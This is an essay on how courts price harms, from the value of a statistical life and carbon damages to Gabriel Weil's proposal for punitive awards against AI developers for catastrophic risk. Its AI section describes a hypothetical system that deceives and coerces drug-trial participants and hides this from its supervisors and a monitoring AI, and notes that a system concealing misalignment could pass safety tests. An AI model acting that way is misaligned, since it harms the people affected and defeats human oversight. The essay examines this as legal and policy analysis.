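Brazilian judges have awarded damages at a price per ton of carbon dioxide, but no American court appears to have done so. A plaintiff seeking such an award would first have to persuade the judge, under the rules on expert evidence, to let the jury hear the price. Damages law would then limit whose losses the award could cover, whereas the social cost of carbon counts everyone's. American courts have faced similar problems in cases about personal injury, chemical spills and punitive damages.

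### The value of a statistical life

Agencies routinely use another contested official number, the value of a statistical life. It is what people pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, scaled up to one death. If 10,000 people would each pay $230 to remove a one in 10,000 risk, together they would pay $2.3 million to prevent one expected death. The Transportation Department used $13.2 million for 2023. In the 1980s, plaintiffs' lawyers began offering juries similar figures to measure hedonic damages, which are for an injured or dead person's lost enjoyment of life.

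In *Mercado v. Ahmed* (Seventh Circuit, 1992), a taxi had hit six-year-old Brian Mercado in a Chicago museum's parking lot. His mother's lawyers called the economist Stanley Smith, who relied on about 75 studies of what consumers pay for safety devices, how much extra workers earn in dangerous jobs, and how governments weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules. From these he valued an average person's enjoyment of life at $2.3 million in 1988 dollars. A neuropsychologist estimated that Brian had lost 66 to 83 percent of his capacity to experience life. After adjusting for Brian's age, Smith put the loss at $2.2 million to $2.8 million.

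The trial judge questioned Smith without the jury present and excluded his testimony, and the Seventh Circuit affirmed. Economists had not agreed on which studies to use, and the studies recorded the choices of ordinary people, who know no more about the value of life than jurors do. The appeals court doubted that the studies measured the value of life at all, because spending on airbags also depends on advertising, safety laws and what people can afford, and a police officer may accept low pay out of civic duty.

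The objection about ordinary people is too broad, because house prices also come from buyers with no special expertise, and courts let appraisers testify about them. The court's better objection was that spending on safety may show how cautious people are rather than how much they value life. What someone would pay to avoid a one in 10,000 risk is poor evidence of the sum that would compensate for decades of severe disability, and multiplying it by 66 percent does not make it better evidence.

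Smith's testimony might not have changed the verdict. The jury awarded $79,000 and nothing for disability. The trial judge thought the jurors had believed Brian's kindergarten teacher, who testified that he was struggling in class before the accident.

Other judges have let Smith testify. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (N.D. Ill. 1985), a father sued after a police officer shot and killed his son. The judge let Smith tell the jury that a life is worth more than the person's earnings. The jury awarded $850,000 for the value of the son's life, plus $300,000 for economic loss and $450,000 for the father's loss of companionship. A Seventh Circuit panel approved in 1987 and, according to *The Hedonic Value of Life*, a page from Smith's own firm, called his testimony "invaluable to the jury". But the full court vacated that opinion and reversed the judgment on other grounds.

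The law firm Reed Smith (1998) reported that many later decisions had rejected such testimony, but that the prospect of a similar expert had significantly raised settlements. In 2000 the Tenth Circuit upheld a trial judge who had let an economist explain hedonic damages but not put a figure on them. In 2004 Nevada's Supreme Court allowed an economist to give the figure as well. The *Mercado* court held only that the trial judge had discretion to exclude Smith's testimony, not that the method had no merit, so a different judge might have admitted the testimony and also been upheld on appeal.

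### Rule 702 and the social cost of carbon

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in federal courts, and many states have similar rules. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to check that an expert's method is reliable and that the testimony fits the question the jury must decide. A judge may ask whether the method can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it produces errors, and whether the field generally accepts it. In 1999, the Court extended these checks to all experts, including economists. Since December 2023, the rule has explicitly required the party calling the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets its requirements.

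*Mercado* came a year before *Daubert*. In *Ayers v. Robinson* (1995), another federal judge in Chicago applied the new *Daubert* test to Smith's method and also excluded his testimony on the value of life.

A climate economist could cite a better record than Smith could, including the outside peer review of EPA's $190 estimate. An opponent could repeat Pindyck's complaint about the damage functions, but a judge could reasonably leave that dispute to cross-examination.

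The opponent could also cite *Mercado* directly, because EPA's estimate uses the value of a statistical life to price deaths from heat, although the comparison is weaker than it looks. Smith applied an average price for small risks to one boy's disability, while EPA applies it to small changes in the risk of death across large populations, as economists intended. EPA also scales the value to each country's income, and jurors might find it harder to accept that a death in India counts for much less than one in Ohio than to accept the mathematics.

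Fit is the more serious problem, because even a perfect estimate of the worldwide harm from a ton of carbon dioxide wouldn't show jurors how much one city lost.

### How courts discount

The discount rate would be less of an obstacle, because the Supreme Court has declined to prescribe one method of setting it for every case. In *Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp. v. Pfeifer* (1983), the trial court had calculated an injured worker's damages under Pennsylvania's rule that future inflation cancels out future interest, which in effect sets the real discount rate at zero. The Supreme Court sent the case back because federal law did not require that rule.

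The Court did say which interest rates to start from. An injured worker should be able to replace his wages without taking investment risks, so the rate should reflect the return on the "best and safest investments." If a trial court used a real rate between 1 and 3 percent in a case of this kind and explained its choice, the justices would not expect an appeals court to reverse it. EPA's near-term rates of 1.5 to 2.5 percent fall inside that range, and the 7 percent in Circular A-4 is well outside it.

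But the *Pfeifer* range works because careers are short. The worker had 12.5 years left before retirement, and lowering the discount rate from 3 to 1 percent raises an award for a steady wage over that period by about 14 percent. The same change raises the award for a loss a century away about sevenfold, so a judge could follow *Pfeifer* exactly and still leave most of the dispute about a climate award unresolved.

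### Natural resource damages

Survey-based values gained legal force in claims over polluted land and water. The 1980 Superfund law, which makes polluters pay for hazardous waste, lets federal and state officials sue as trustees for damaged natural resources. It also required the government to write procedures for calculating the damages. If trustees follow those procedures, the court presumes their figure is accurate unless the polluter proves otherwise.

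The Interior Department's main procedures, issued in 1986, limited damages to the lesser of the cost of restoring a resource and the value of its lost uses. They also relied on market prices wherever those existed. Ten states, three environmental groups and several industry parties challenged the procedures in *State of Ohio v. United States Department of the Interior* (1989). The D.C. Circuit illustrated their effect with a hypothetical spill that kills a colony of fur seals. The pelts were worth about $15 each, so damages for a hundred dead seals would be about $1,500, even if restoring the colony cost more.

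The court struck down both the limit and the preference for market prices. Kopp, Portney and Smith's *Natural Resource Damages* (1990) called the result a shift in the economics of these claims in its subtitle. Trustees could now seek the cost of restoration and count what people would pay to preserve a resource even if they never visited it.

That value has no market price, so economists estimate it by surveying people, a method called contingent valuation. Industry argued that the answers would overstate damages, since respondents don't have to pay the sums they name. The D.C. Circuit upheld the department's use of the method and the presumption in its favour. In a later case brought by General Electric, the court said it had "largely sustained" the department's rules.

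After the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, a survey for the state found that the median household would pay $31 to prevent another such spill, or about $2.8 billion across the country's households. Exxon had by then settled the state and federal governments' civil claims for $900 million. Congress passed a separate law on oil spills in 1990 that required the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to write damage rules. NOAA asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether such surveys could be trusted.

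The panel reported in January 1993 that a good survey was "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process". Its conditions were strict:

- Interviewers should question a random sample of people, preferably face to face.
- They should describe the damage accurately and ask for a yes or no vote on a specific payment, as in a referendum.
- They should ask what people would pay to prevent the damage, not what they would accept to put up with it, because the second answer is usually larger.
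- They should remind people of their budgets and of other places like the one at stake.
- The answers should change sensibly with the amount of damage.

Surveys often failed the last condition. William Desvousges and colleagues had asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Answers that vary so little with the number of birds are a poor measure of what a bird is worth, and a survey about a much larger disaster could have the same flaw.

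These surveys have influenced settlements more than verdicts, because few natural resource claims reach trial. NOAA's final rules of 1996 also shifted the emphasis to the cost of restoration projects, which engineers can estimate without surveying people about the value of wildlife.

The statute still solves several problems that a court would face if it used the social cost of carbon. It authorizes a public official to sue as trustee, requires the trustee to spend the money on restoration, and forbids collecting twice for the same damage. Congress has passed nothing similar for carbon dioxide, so even an official carbon value would carry no presumption.

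### Punishing harm that might have happened

Punitive damages look more promising for a plaintiff who wants a defendant to pay for a large risk, because they don't have to match the plaintiff's loss. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), an oil and gas company had used a worthless deed to challenge another company's rights to land, hoping to cut the royalties it owed. The other company spent $19,000 defending its title. The jury added $10 million in punitive damages, 526 times as much, and the Supreme Court upheld the award.

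Justice John Paul Stevens's lead opinion compared the $10 million with the harm the scheme would have done if it had worked, when the victim could have lost millions in royalties. He borrowed an example from a West Virginia court, in which a man fires into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could reasonably award thousands of dollars in punitive damages because the man risked far more harm than he caused.

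Only three justices joined this reasoning in full, but a majority used the phrase "harm or potential harm" in *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996). The majority set out three factors for judging a punitive award: how blameworthy the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm or potential harm to the plaintiff, and what penalties the law provides for similar conduct.

*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) made the comparison with harm much stricter. A Utah jury had found that an insurer acted in bad faith toward a policyholder, and the courts set compensation at $1 million and punitive damages at $145 million. The Supreme Court rejected the punitive award. It set no fixed limit but said that few awards more than nine times compensation would be constitutional, and that when compensation is large, punitive damages might be limited to about the same amount. A higher ratio may be acceptable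 when especially bad conduct causes only a small economic loss, or when the harm is hard to detect or price. On remand, Utah's Supreme Court set the punitive award at about $9 million.

The Court also faulted the Utah courts for punishing the insurer for its nationwide conduct, much of which was unlike its treatment of the Campbells. Four years later, the Court considered injuries to people who were not parties to the lawsuit.

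### Harm to strangers

In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the widow of Jesse Williams, an Oregon smoker, sued the company for deceit. Her lawyer asked the jury to think about how many other people like him had smoked in Oregon over the previous 40 years. The jury awarded $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages.

The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring "strangers to the litigation". The defendant can't answer claims by people who aren't in court, for example by arguing that a particular smoker knew the risks and was not deceived. The jury also has no sound basis for deciding how many strangers suffered, or how badly. The Court added that "potential harm" in its earlier cases meant potential harm to the plaintiff.

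Almost all the harm counted in the social cost of carbon falls on people other than the plaintiff. Suppose a city of 100,000 people sues a company over 100 million tons of emissions. At $190 a ton, the worldwide harm is $19 billion. If that harm fell equally on 8 billion people, the city's share would be $237,500. Punitive damages of nine times that sum would bring the total to about $2.4 million, roughly one eight-thousandth of the worldwide harm. Some places suffer far more than others, but even a city hit a hundred times harder than average would recover little more than 1 percent of the $19 billion, including punitive damages.

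Supporters of larger awards can point first to *Philip Morris*, which lets jurors consider harm to others when deciding how blameworthy the conduct was. Conduct that endangers millions is worse than conduct that endangers one person, and the award can reflect that. Stevens, in dissent, saw no difference between this and punishing the defendant for the harm to others. The distinction still affects the calculation, because a lawyer may tell the jury that the danger was global but may not ask it to multiply the tons emitted by $190.

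A class action or a state's suit on behalf of its residents could also let a jury count harm to more people, because the opinion refers to injuries to people whom the plaintiff does not represent. But even California could sue on behalf of only about 39 million of the world's people.

The law professor Catherine Sharkey argued in *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (2003) that part of a punitive award compensates for harm to people outside the case, and that courts should treat that part as compensation and pay it into a fund for them. Supporters can say that *Philip Morris* limits punishment but not this kind of compensation, which is an appealing argument if the purpose is to make companies pay for the harm they cause. But calling the award compensation doesn't give the defendant a chance to contest each stranger's claim, which was half of the Court's objection. An official estimate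 of total harm might help with the other half, the lack of any standard for the amount.

Legislatures have more freedom than juries here. Congress could tax each ton at its worldwide cost without identifying a single victim.

Oregon's Supreme Court upheld the *Philip Morris* award again because the company's proposed jury instruction had been wrong on a separate point of state law, and in 2009 the U.S. Supreme Court left that decision in place.

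### Turning the social cost of carbon into a claim

In *Quantifying climate loss and damage consistent with a social cost of carbon* (*Nature*, March 2026), Marshall Burke and colleagues estimated how much past emissions from particular countries and companies had harmed, and would still harm, each country. A damages claim needs this kind of breakdown because it has to show one victim's losses, including those already suffered.

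According to the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's summary, *Study links past emissions to trillions in future economic damages*, American emissions since 1990 have caused more than $10 trillion of harm, including $500 billion in India, $330 billion in Brazil, $1.4 trillion in Europe and nearly $3 trillion in the United States. The domestic share, almost a third, is about twice the share implied by the first Trump administration's values.

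The breakdown by country partly solves the problem of counting harm to strangers. India could in principle claim $500 billion for its own losses without including Brazil's. A city would need a much finer breakdown, and local damage estimates are usually less certain than national ones.

The calculation also has to bring past and future losses to one date. If the claim is made in year T and Lₜ is the plaintiff's extra loss in year t, one simple way is:

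claim = Σ Lₜ × (1 + r)^(T − t)

A higher rate r increases the present value of past losses, which accrue interest, and reduces the present value of future losses, which are discounted. At 2 percent, a $100 loss 30 years ago is worth $181 today and a $100 loss 30 years from now is worth $55. At 5 percent, the figures are $432 and $23. A defendant who argues for a high rate to reduce the future losses would therefore also increase the past ones, unless the court sets interest on past losses separately.

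For most emitters, future losses are far larger than past ones. The researchers attributed $3 trillion of harm by 2020 to the oil that Saudi Aramco, the world's largest corporate emitter, produced between 1988 and 2015. If those emissions stay in the atmosphere until 2100, the figure rises to $64 trillion. Less than 5 percent of that harm had occurred by 2020, so a claim for the full amount would rest mainly on projections.

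The estimates also depend heavily on how long a hot year holds back an economy. Including these delayed effects made the Aramco figure nearly five times what it was in the team's 2023 version. Burke said the effects are visible in the data, but a defendant's expert would focus on them, especially after the retraction of the *Nature* study by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, which also estimated effects on growth. The team calls its estimates conservative because they leave out biodiversity and other losses that don't appear in economic output.

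Several choices in the method are legal or moral. The researchers counted national emissions from 1990, around the time governments adopted the first global climate treaty, and a court might choose another date. Someone also has to divide responsibility between the company that sells oil and the driver who burns it. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers accept that their figures don't necessarily show what emitters owe.

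### Boulder's suit and the state cost-recovery laws

The American climate suits now in court take a more traditional approach. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor Energy in 2018, alleging that the companies had misled the public about fossil fuels. The city and county seek compensation for their own costs from floods, wildfires and drought, and have not named a sum. National Law Review's *Future of Climate Liability Litigation Up in the Air in Suncor* (2026) counts nearly 60 state and local governments that have brought such suits since 2017.

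Because Boulder claims only local losses, it avoids much of the difficulty in *Philip Morris*. But the emissions that caused those losses came from around the world, and the companies argue that only federal law can govern them. The Colorado Supreme Court rejected that argument in May 2025. Colorado Politics' *U.S. Supreme Court to hear bid by oil companies* (2026) quotes Justice Richard Gabriel as saying that a lawsuit isn't regulation "merely because it might have an impact" on how companies behave. A dissenting justice predicted "regulatory chaos" if every local government could sue.

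Hawaii's Supreme Court has also let such a case proceed, but the Second Circuit and Maryland's highest court have ruled the other way. National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder Brings Future of State Climate Litigation Before Supreme Court* (2026) quotes the Maryland court's objection to using state law "to regulate global conduct that is purportedly causing global harm".

The U.S. Supreme Court heard the Boulder case on October 5, 2026. The companies' lawyer warned that 90,000 municipalities could ask juries for catastrophic damages, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026). Boulder's lawyer replied that the suit would only make the companies pay for part of the harm they cause. Economists justify damages the same way, but the argument also helps the companies' case, because making producers pay for harm is a standard way to reduce it. Even some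 liberal justices asked whether the suit would have the same effect as an order to cut emissions.

Justice Kavanaugh repeatedly said that earlier decisions had made interstate pollution a federal matter (CBS News, *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought it was too early for the Court to step in, and the Court could dismiss the appeal on that ground. Justice Samuel Alito did not take part, and a four-to-four split would leave the Colorado ruling in place. The decision was still pending on November 20, according to *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026). No jury has heard Boulder's evidence, so no court has had to choose how to measure its losses.

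New York tried to avoid juries. Its 2024 Climate Change Superfund Act would have charged large fossil fuel companies a total of $75 billion over 25 years for roads, drains and other works to prepare the state for climate change. Each company responsible for more than a billion tons of emissions between 2000 and 2024 would have paid according to its share of those companies' combined emissions, so a company with a 4 percent share would have owed $3 billion. The state didn't need a social cost of carbon because the law used tons only to divide a fixed bill for the state's own costs.

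Two federal judges blocked New York's Climate Change Superfund Act in 2026. On August 31, Judge Brenda Sannes ruled that the federal Clean Air Act overrides the state law, finding "very little daylight" between it and the damages suit the Second Circuit had rejected in 2021, according to Mondaq's *U.S. District Court Strikes New York Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026). A law professor told Mother Jones that the 2021 decision did not bind Sannes. That seems too strong, since district judges in New York must follow the Second Circuit, although she could have treated a statute differently from a lawsuit. Judge Kevin Castel reached the same result on September 23. Both judges also held that charging companies for foreign emissions would intrude on federal control of foreign affairs.

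New York filed notices of appeal in both cases on October 23, as Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions* (2026) reports. Sannes did not decide whether the charge was an excessive fine or violated due process, so those objections could return if the state wins its appeal. Vermont's 2024 law, the first of this kind, remains in effect while a challenge proceeds, according to Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued* (2026).

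## Pricing an AI catastrophe in a punitive award

Under *Philip Morris*, a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Gabriel Weil's proposal goes further than the award in that case, because it would charge an AI developer for injuries that nobody has suffered. Weil, who teaches law at Touro University and used to campaign for a carbon tax, made the proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He has since retitled the paper *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, and the *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish it in 2027.

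### Why compensation cannot deter the largest losses

A developer can't pay more in damages than it owns. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the example of a company worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. The cautious way has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the more profitable way has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion. Suppose the company is worth $800 billion. Its expected legal bill is $8 billion either way, so liability gives it no reason to choose the cautious release, even though the other release raises the expected harm from $10 billion to $50 billion.

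Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, concludes that negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, should be the main basis for holding developers liable. A careful developer might then pay nothing, so precautions are worth paying for even when the possible loss exceeds its assets. Weil prefers strict liability, under which the defendant pays however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, which are already subject to strict liability. He would address the problem of bankruptcy by charging for the risk in an earlier case that the developer can afford to lose.

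### The clinical trial and the $2 billion

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human supervisors and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing $100,000 of harm to each, or $10 million in total.

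In Weil's view, the developer was lucky that the system revealed its willingness to deceive people in pursuit of a goal over just one drug trial. A system with more ambitious goals might have waited for a chance to do far more damage, and whoever deployed this one couldn't have been confident that it would do so little. Suppose the jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with an average loss of $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

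The $20 million is more than the participants need to make up for their injuries. The award is meant to influence the next developer, who would weigh a possible $2 billion bill before deploying a similar system.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for dividing the money when a system has harmed people in different ways:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

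S is one plaintiff's punitive award, and N is the expected uninsurable harm, which is $2 billion in the example. C_P is that plaintiff's compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm from the defendant's conduct. E_P is an elasticity, the percentage by which the catastrophic risk falls when precautions reduce this plaintiff's expected harm by 1 percent. E_A is the average elasticity across all the compensable harm.

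Suppose a system does $6 million of harm to patients it deceived and $4 million to customers it overcharged through arithmetic mistakes. Preventing the deception would have greatly reduced the catastrophic risk (an elasticity of 0.8), while fixing the arithmetic would hardly have affected it (0.05). The average elasticity, weighted by harm, is 0.5. Each group's share of the $2 billion is its share of the harm multiplied by the ratio of its elasticity to that average. The patients receive $2 billion × 0.6 × 1.6, or $1.92 billion, and the customers receive $2 billion × 0.4 × 0.1, or $80 million. Most of the punishment is therefore for the deception, because preventing it would have reduced the catastrophic risk much more.

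Weil's formula is ambiguous in a way that could change the total award tenfold. If, before deploying the system, the developer puts the chance of a failure like the drug trial at 10 percent, a $2 billion award makes it expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The court would have to award $20 billion for the developer to expect to pay the full $2 billion. Weil defines C_T as *expected* compensable harm, which would produce the $20 billion award, since the $10 million of actual harm is ten times the $1 million expected. But he then says that courts can estimate C_T from the harm the system has actually done, which removes the tenfold increase. The drug trial example doesn't include that increase either.

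An award of $20 billion might also be impossible to collect. Weil says in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that, as he understands it, the largest insurance policies now cover around $10 billion. The rarer near misses are, the larger each award has to be, and the more likely it is to bankrupt the company.

### Why Weil would tax carbon but sue AI developers

Weil himself compares AI with carbon but favours a different remedy for each. Everyone contributes to climate change, so a flood victim can't trace the damage to one company's emissions, but each ton's contribution to the risk is fairly easy to measure, so he favours a carbon tax. He favours lawsuits for AI because he expects victims to be able to identify the system that harmed them, while nobody can measure in advance how much risk a particular system adds.

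The comparison works well for ordinary injuries. The drug trial participants know which system deceived them, and a court can value their injuries without any theory of AI risk. But tracing those injuries doesn't help a court calculate the $2 billion, which is a price for the system's contribution to catastrophic risk. Weil thinks that contribution is too hard to measure for a tax, but his punitive award depends on the same measurement.

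Weil answers that a jury will know more than a tax collector, because by the time of the trial the system will have failed in a particular way. His own rules limit how much this helps. N is what a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated at the time of training or deployment, and Weil says evaluators shouldn't treat the accident itself as a reason to raise their probabilities. The accident can show them which kinds of disaster to study, and may lead to documents that show what the developer knew. That is useful evidence about the developer's carelessness, but the jury still has to put a number on a disaster that didn't occur.

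Weil (2025) also argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that liability works well in a field where experts disagree, because regulators need agreement in advance, while liability is based on actual injuries. This is a good argument for compensatory damages, but it doesn't extend to punitive damages for a near miss, where the jury has to price the disputed risk.

### Trout's objections and Weil's answers

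*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) makes four objections to the proposal. Weil gave Trout comments on the paper and addresses much the same points in general terms in his essays and interviews.

Trout first objects that nobody has used punitive damages this way, and that doing so might violate due process. Weil accepts that the legal barriers are "formidable". Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, which most victims of an AI accident couldn't prove, and courts distrust awards that are many times the compensation. He replies that punitive damages exist partly because compensation alone deters too little, and that state courts or legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement. The due process limits would still apply, because they come from the federal Constitution.

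The recklessness requirement may be less of an obstacle in the worst cases. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer who defended a release by saying it had no way to reduce a known danger would invite punitive damages under current law.

The second objection is that courts may struggle to find small harms associated with uninsurable risks. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if developers expect few near misses. It also fails if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents do little about large ones. He doesn't think either is likely, but his own example suggests why the first might be. The system he fears most hides its misalignment until it can do great damage, so nobody would have a reason to sue beforehand. A developer could also train away the failures that lead to lawsuits and leave the underlying danger in place. The elasticities are supposed to prevent that, but they are probably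 the hardest part of the formula to estimate.

Trout also expects courts' estimates to be improvised and to vary widely. In the AXRP interview, Weil says juries don't need to be accurate as long as they aren't biased, because a developer responds to the award it expects on average. That holds only if the developer can pay. Suppose the right award is $2 billion and the developer is worth $5 billion. If nine juries in ten award nothing and the tenth awards $20 billion, the average award is right. But the developer can pay only $5 billion of the $20 billion, so it expects to pay $500 million on average. Judges who cut the largest awards would lower that figure further.

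Finally, Trout doubts that such unpredictable awards would persuade developers to take more care, since good lawyers might be a safer investment. If $50 million of legal work cuts an expected $2 billion award by a quarter, it saves $500 million. Safety work that halves the risk would save $1 billion, but only if the jury can tell that the risk has halved.

Weil's general reply to doubts about measurement is that every policy to reduce AI risk relies, at least implicitly, on an estimate of that risk. This is true, but some policies need a much rougher estimate than others. Suppose a $10 million test would halve the catastrophic risk from a model. A regulator who puts that risk above $20 million can require the test without deciding whether the right figure is $100 million or $20 billion, but a jury has to choose a figure to set the award.

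### What an official AI value would need

To publish an AI counterpart to the social cost of carbon, a government would need a unit of risk, a loss model, probabilities and a cap.

The closest equivalent to a ton of carbon dioxide is compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill covering general-purpose models that are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Trout would charge developers a fee for each training run based on effective compute, which adjusts for the efficiency of the software. Regulators can count operations much as they count tons. But two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and Weil objects to taxing AI in general when the aim is to discourage unsafe systems.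 He wants what he calls a "misalignment tax" instead.

The Future of Life Institute bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The thresholds are fairly consistent, since 100 deaths come to $1.3 billion at the Transportation Department's 2023 value of a statistical life. But a court can't use them to estimate how often a $1 billion disaster would grow into a $1 trillion one. The damage functions in the climate models were weak at high temperatures, but they at least produced an estimate for the equivalent question. Trout would have a government agency estimate the harm from each kind of disaster.

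The bill also shows how far Weil's idea is from current legislative proposals. It imposes strict liability only after a catastrophe, so it wouldn't apply to the drug trial. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would cover smaller harms. It makes the developer liable when its system does something that would be a tort (a civil wrong) if a person did it, as long as users and intermediaries neither intended nor could have foreseen it. That would help the participants recover their $10 million.

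The probabilities are harder to find. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among people with strong forecasting records. AI has advanced a great deal since the survey and the tournament.

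Another problem is that these figures concern all AI over many decades, whereas Weil says the jury should ask what the developer ought to have thought about one system. If a court spread the 3 percent evenly over 300 major releases, each would carry 0.01 percent, but both the number of releases and the even split would be guesses. An even split would also charge the safest developer as much as the most reckless.

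Weil suggests building the probability for each system from tests. For every route to a catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that it would do it if it could:

N = Σ P(capable) × P(acts | capable) × loss, summed over the routes considered

If there is a 20 percent chance that the system is capable of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and a 1 percent chance that it would do so if capable, the probability of disaster is 0.2 percent and the expected loss is $2 billion, as in the drug trial example. Weil calls the sum of the expected losses from each route to disaster a lower bound, because evaluators will have missed some routes. That is right only if they haven't overestimated the losses from the routes they included or counted the same disaster twice.

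The small probabilities are difficult to test. If a system behaves safely in 300 independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves less than about 1 percent of the time. Lowering that bound to 0.01 percent takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble real use, and a system that hides its intentions, like the one in Weil's example, might pass all of them.

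Weitzman and Nordhaus disagreed about the cap, which can easily determine the award. In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines a system that could kill a million people, with a probability of 0.01 percent, or wipe out humanity, with a probability of 0.0001 percent. At $13.2 million a life, the million deaths add about $1.3 billion to the expected loss, and the extinction of 8 billion people adds about $106 billion. Extinction, the outcome that experts know least about, therefore accounts for nearly 99 percent of the award. Weil also wants developers to account for the loss of all future civilisation, which would raise the figure much further.

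A lower boundary also matters, because the award should cover only losses that compensatory damages can't. Weil used $1 trillion in his paper, but says courts should start nearer to what insurers now offer and let a developer prove that it can buy more coverage. A company with a $100 billion policy would then face punitive damages only for the risk of larger losses. But there are limits to what insurers will cover, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) includes a bounded maximum loss among the conditions for insuring a risk.

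### The evidence a court would have

Lawsuits over chatbots suggest what evidence a jury might see. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025 over the suicide of a teenage boy, the complaint alleges that the company cut months of planned safety testing to one week. OpenAI answered that the model had passed thorough testing. The court hasn't had to consider a wider catastrophe, but a near-miss case would probably involve similar evidence, such as test results, release schedules and objections from staff.

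Evidence of this kind can show that a developer ignored warnings, which is relevant to whether the developer was reckless and therefore to whether the jury may award punitive damages. It is much less useful for determining whether the chance of a catastrophe was 0.2 percent or 0.002 percent. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss would be $2 billion at the higher probability and $20 million at the lower.

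Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability also discourages companies from looking for this evidence. A developer that runs a careful study and finds a 0.2 percent risk has given plaintiffs their best evidence against it. Weil's test partly addresses this problem because it counts what the developer reasonably should have known as well as what it knew. But a plaintiff would find it hard to prove what a study would have found if the developer never ran it.

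Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could instead add damages when a developer that loses a case failed to disclose the incident or failed to employ independent evaluators. A court wouldn't have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe to check whether a company hired an evaluator. These awards would follow the size of the risk less closely than Weil's, but they would be much easier to calculate and would give the developer a reason to gather evidence. Ramakrishnan doubts that they would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for regulating AI through tort law, but he now thinks that dangerous capabilities are emerging and that regulation in advance is urgent.

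### The $2 billion under the carbon conventions

The disputes over carbon were largely about how to discount, whose harm to count and how to combine different estimates. Applying each choice separately to Weil's example gives these awards:

| Choice | Punitive award |
|---|---|
| Weil's figures | $2 billion |
| Loss 20 years away, discounted at 2% | $1.35 billion |
| Loss 20 years away, discounted at 3% | $1.11 billion |
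| Loss 20 years away, discounted at 7% | $0.52 billion |
| Only the domestic quarter of the harm | $0.5 billion |
| Mean of ten experts' probabilities | $2.09 billion |
| Median of the same ten | $0.1 billion |
| No more than nine times compensation | $90 million |

The discount rate matters far less for an AI award than for carbon. Lowering it from 7 to 2 percent multiplies the award by 2.6 if the loss is 20 years away, but by about 120 if it is a century away. Even 20 years may be too long for one AI system, which its developer will probably replace much sooner. If the loss is five years away, the award is $1.81 billion at 2 percent, $1.73 billion at 3 percent and $1.43 billion at 7 percent. The rate would matter much more if the loss included future generations. A constant yearly loss that never ends is worth 50 times its annual amount at 2 percent, but only about 14 times at 7 percent.

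The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output, so a quarter is a plausible figure for the domestic share of the harm. *Philip Morris* may impose a much tighter limit for a private plaintiff, because only potential harm to the plaintiff counts under that decision. If $1 trillion of losses fell equally on 8 billion people, each would lose $125. At a probability of 0.2 percent, the expected loss is 25 cents each, or $25 for all 100 participants in the drug trial.

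The expert rows assume that nine experts put the probability at 0.01 percent and one puts it at 2 percent. The mean is 0.209 percent and the median is 0.01 percent, so using the mean makes the award about 21 times larger. As with the carbon studies, one outlier dominates the mean. Here the tenth expert accounts for about 96 percent of it, and a defendant will ask why the jury should trust that witness as much as each of the other nine.

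Together, these choices can change the award by a factor of 100, more than any one of them alone, even when the system and the experts' opinions are the same. Using the median, only the domestic quarter of the harm, and a 3 percent discount rate over 20 years reduces the award to about $14 million. Using the mean, worldwide harm, and a 2 percent rate makes it about $1.4 billion.

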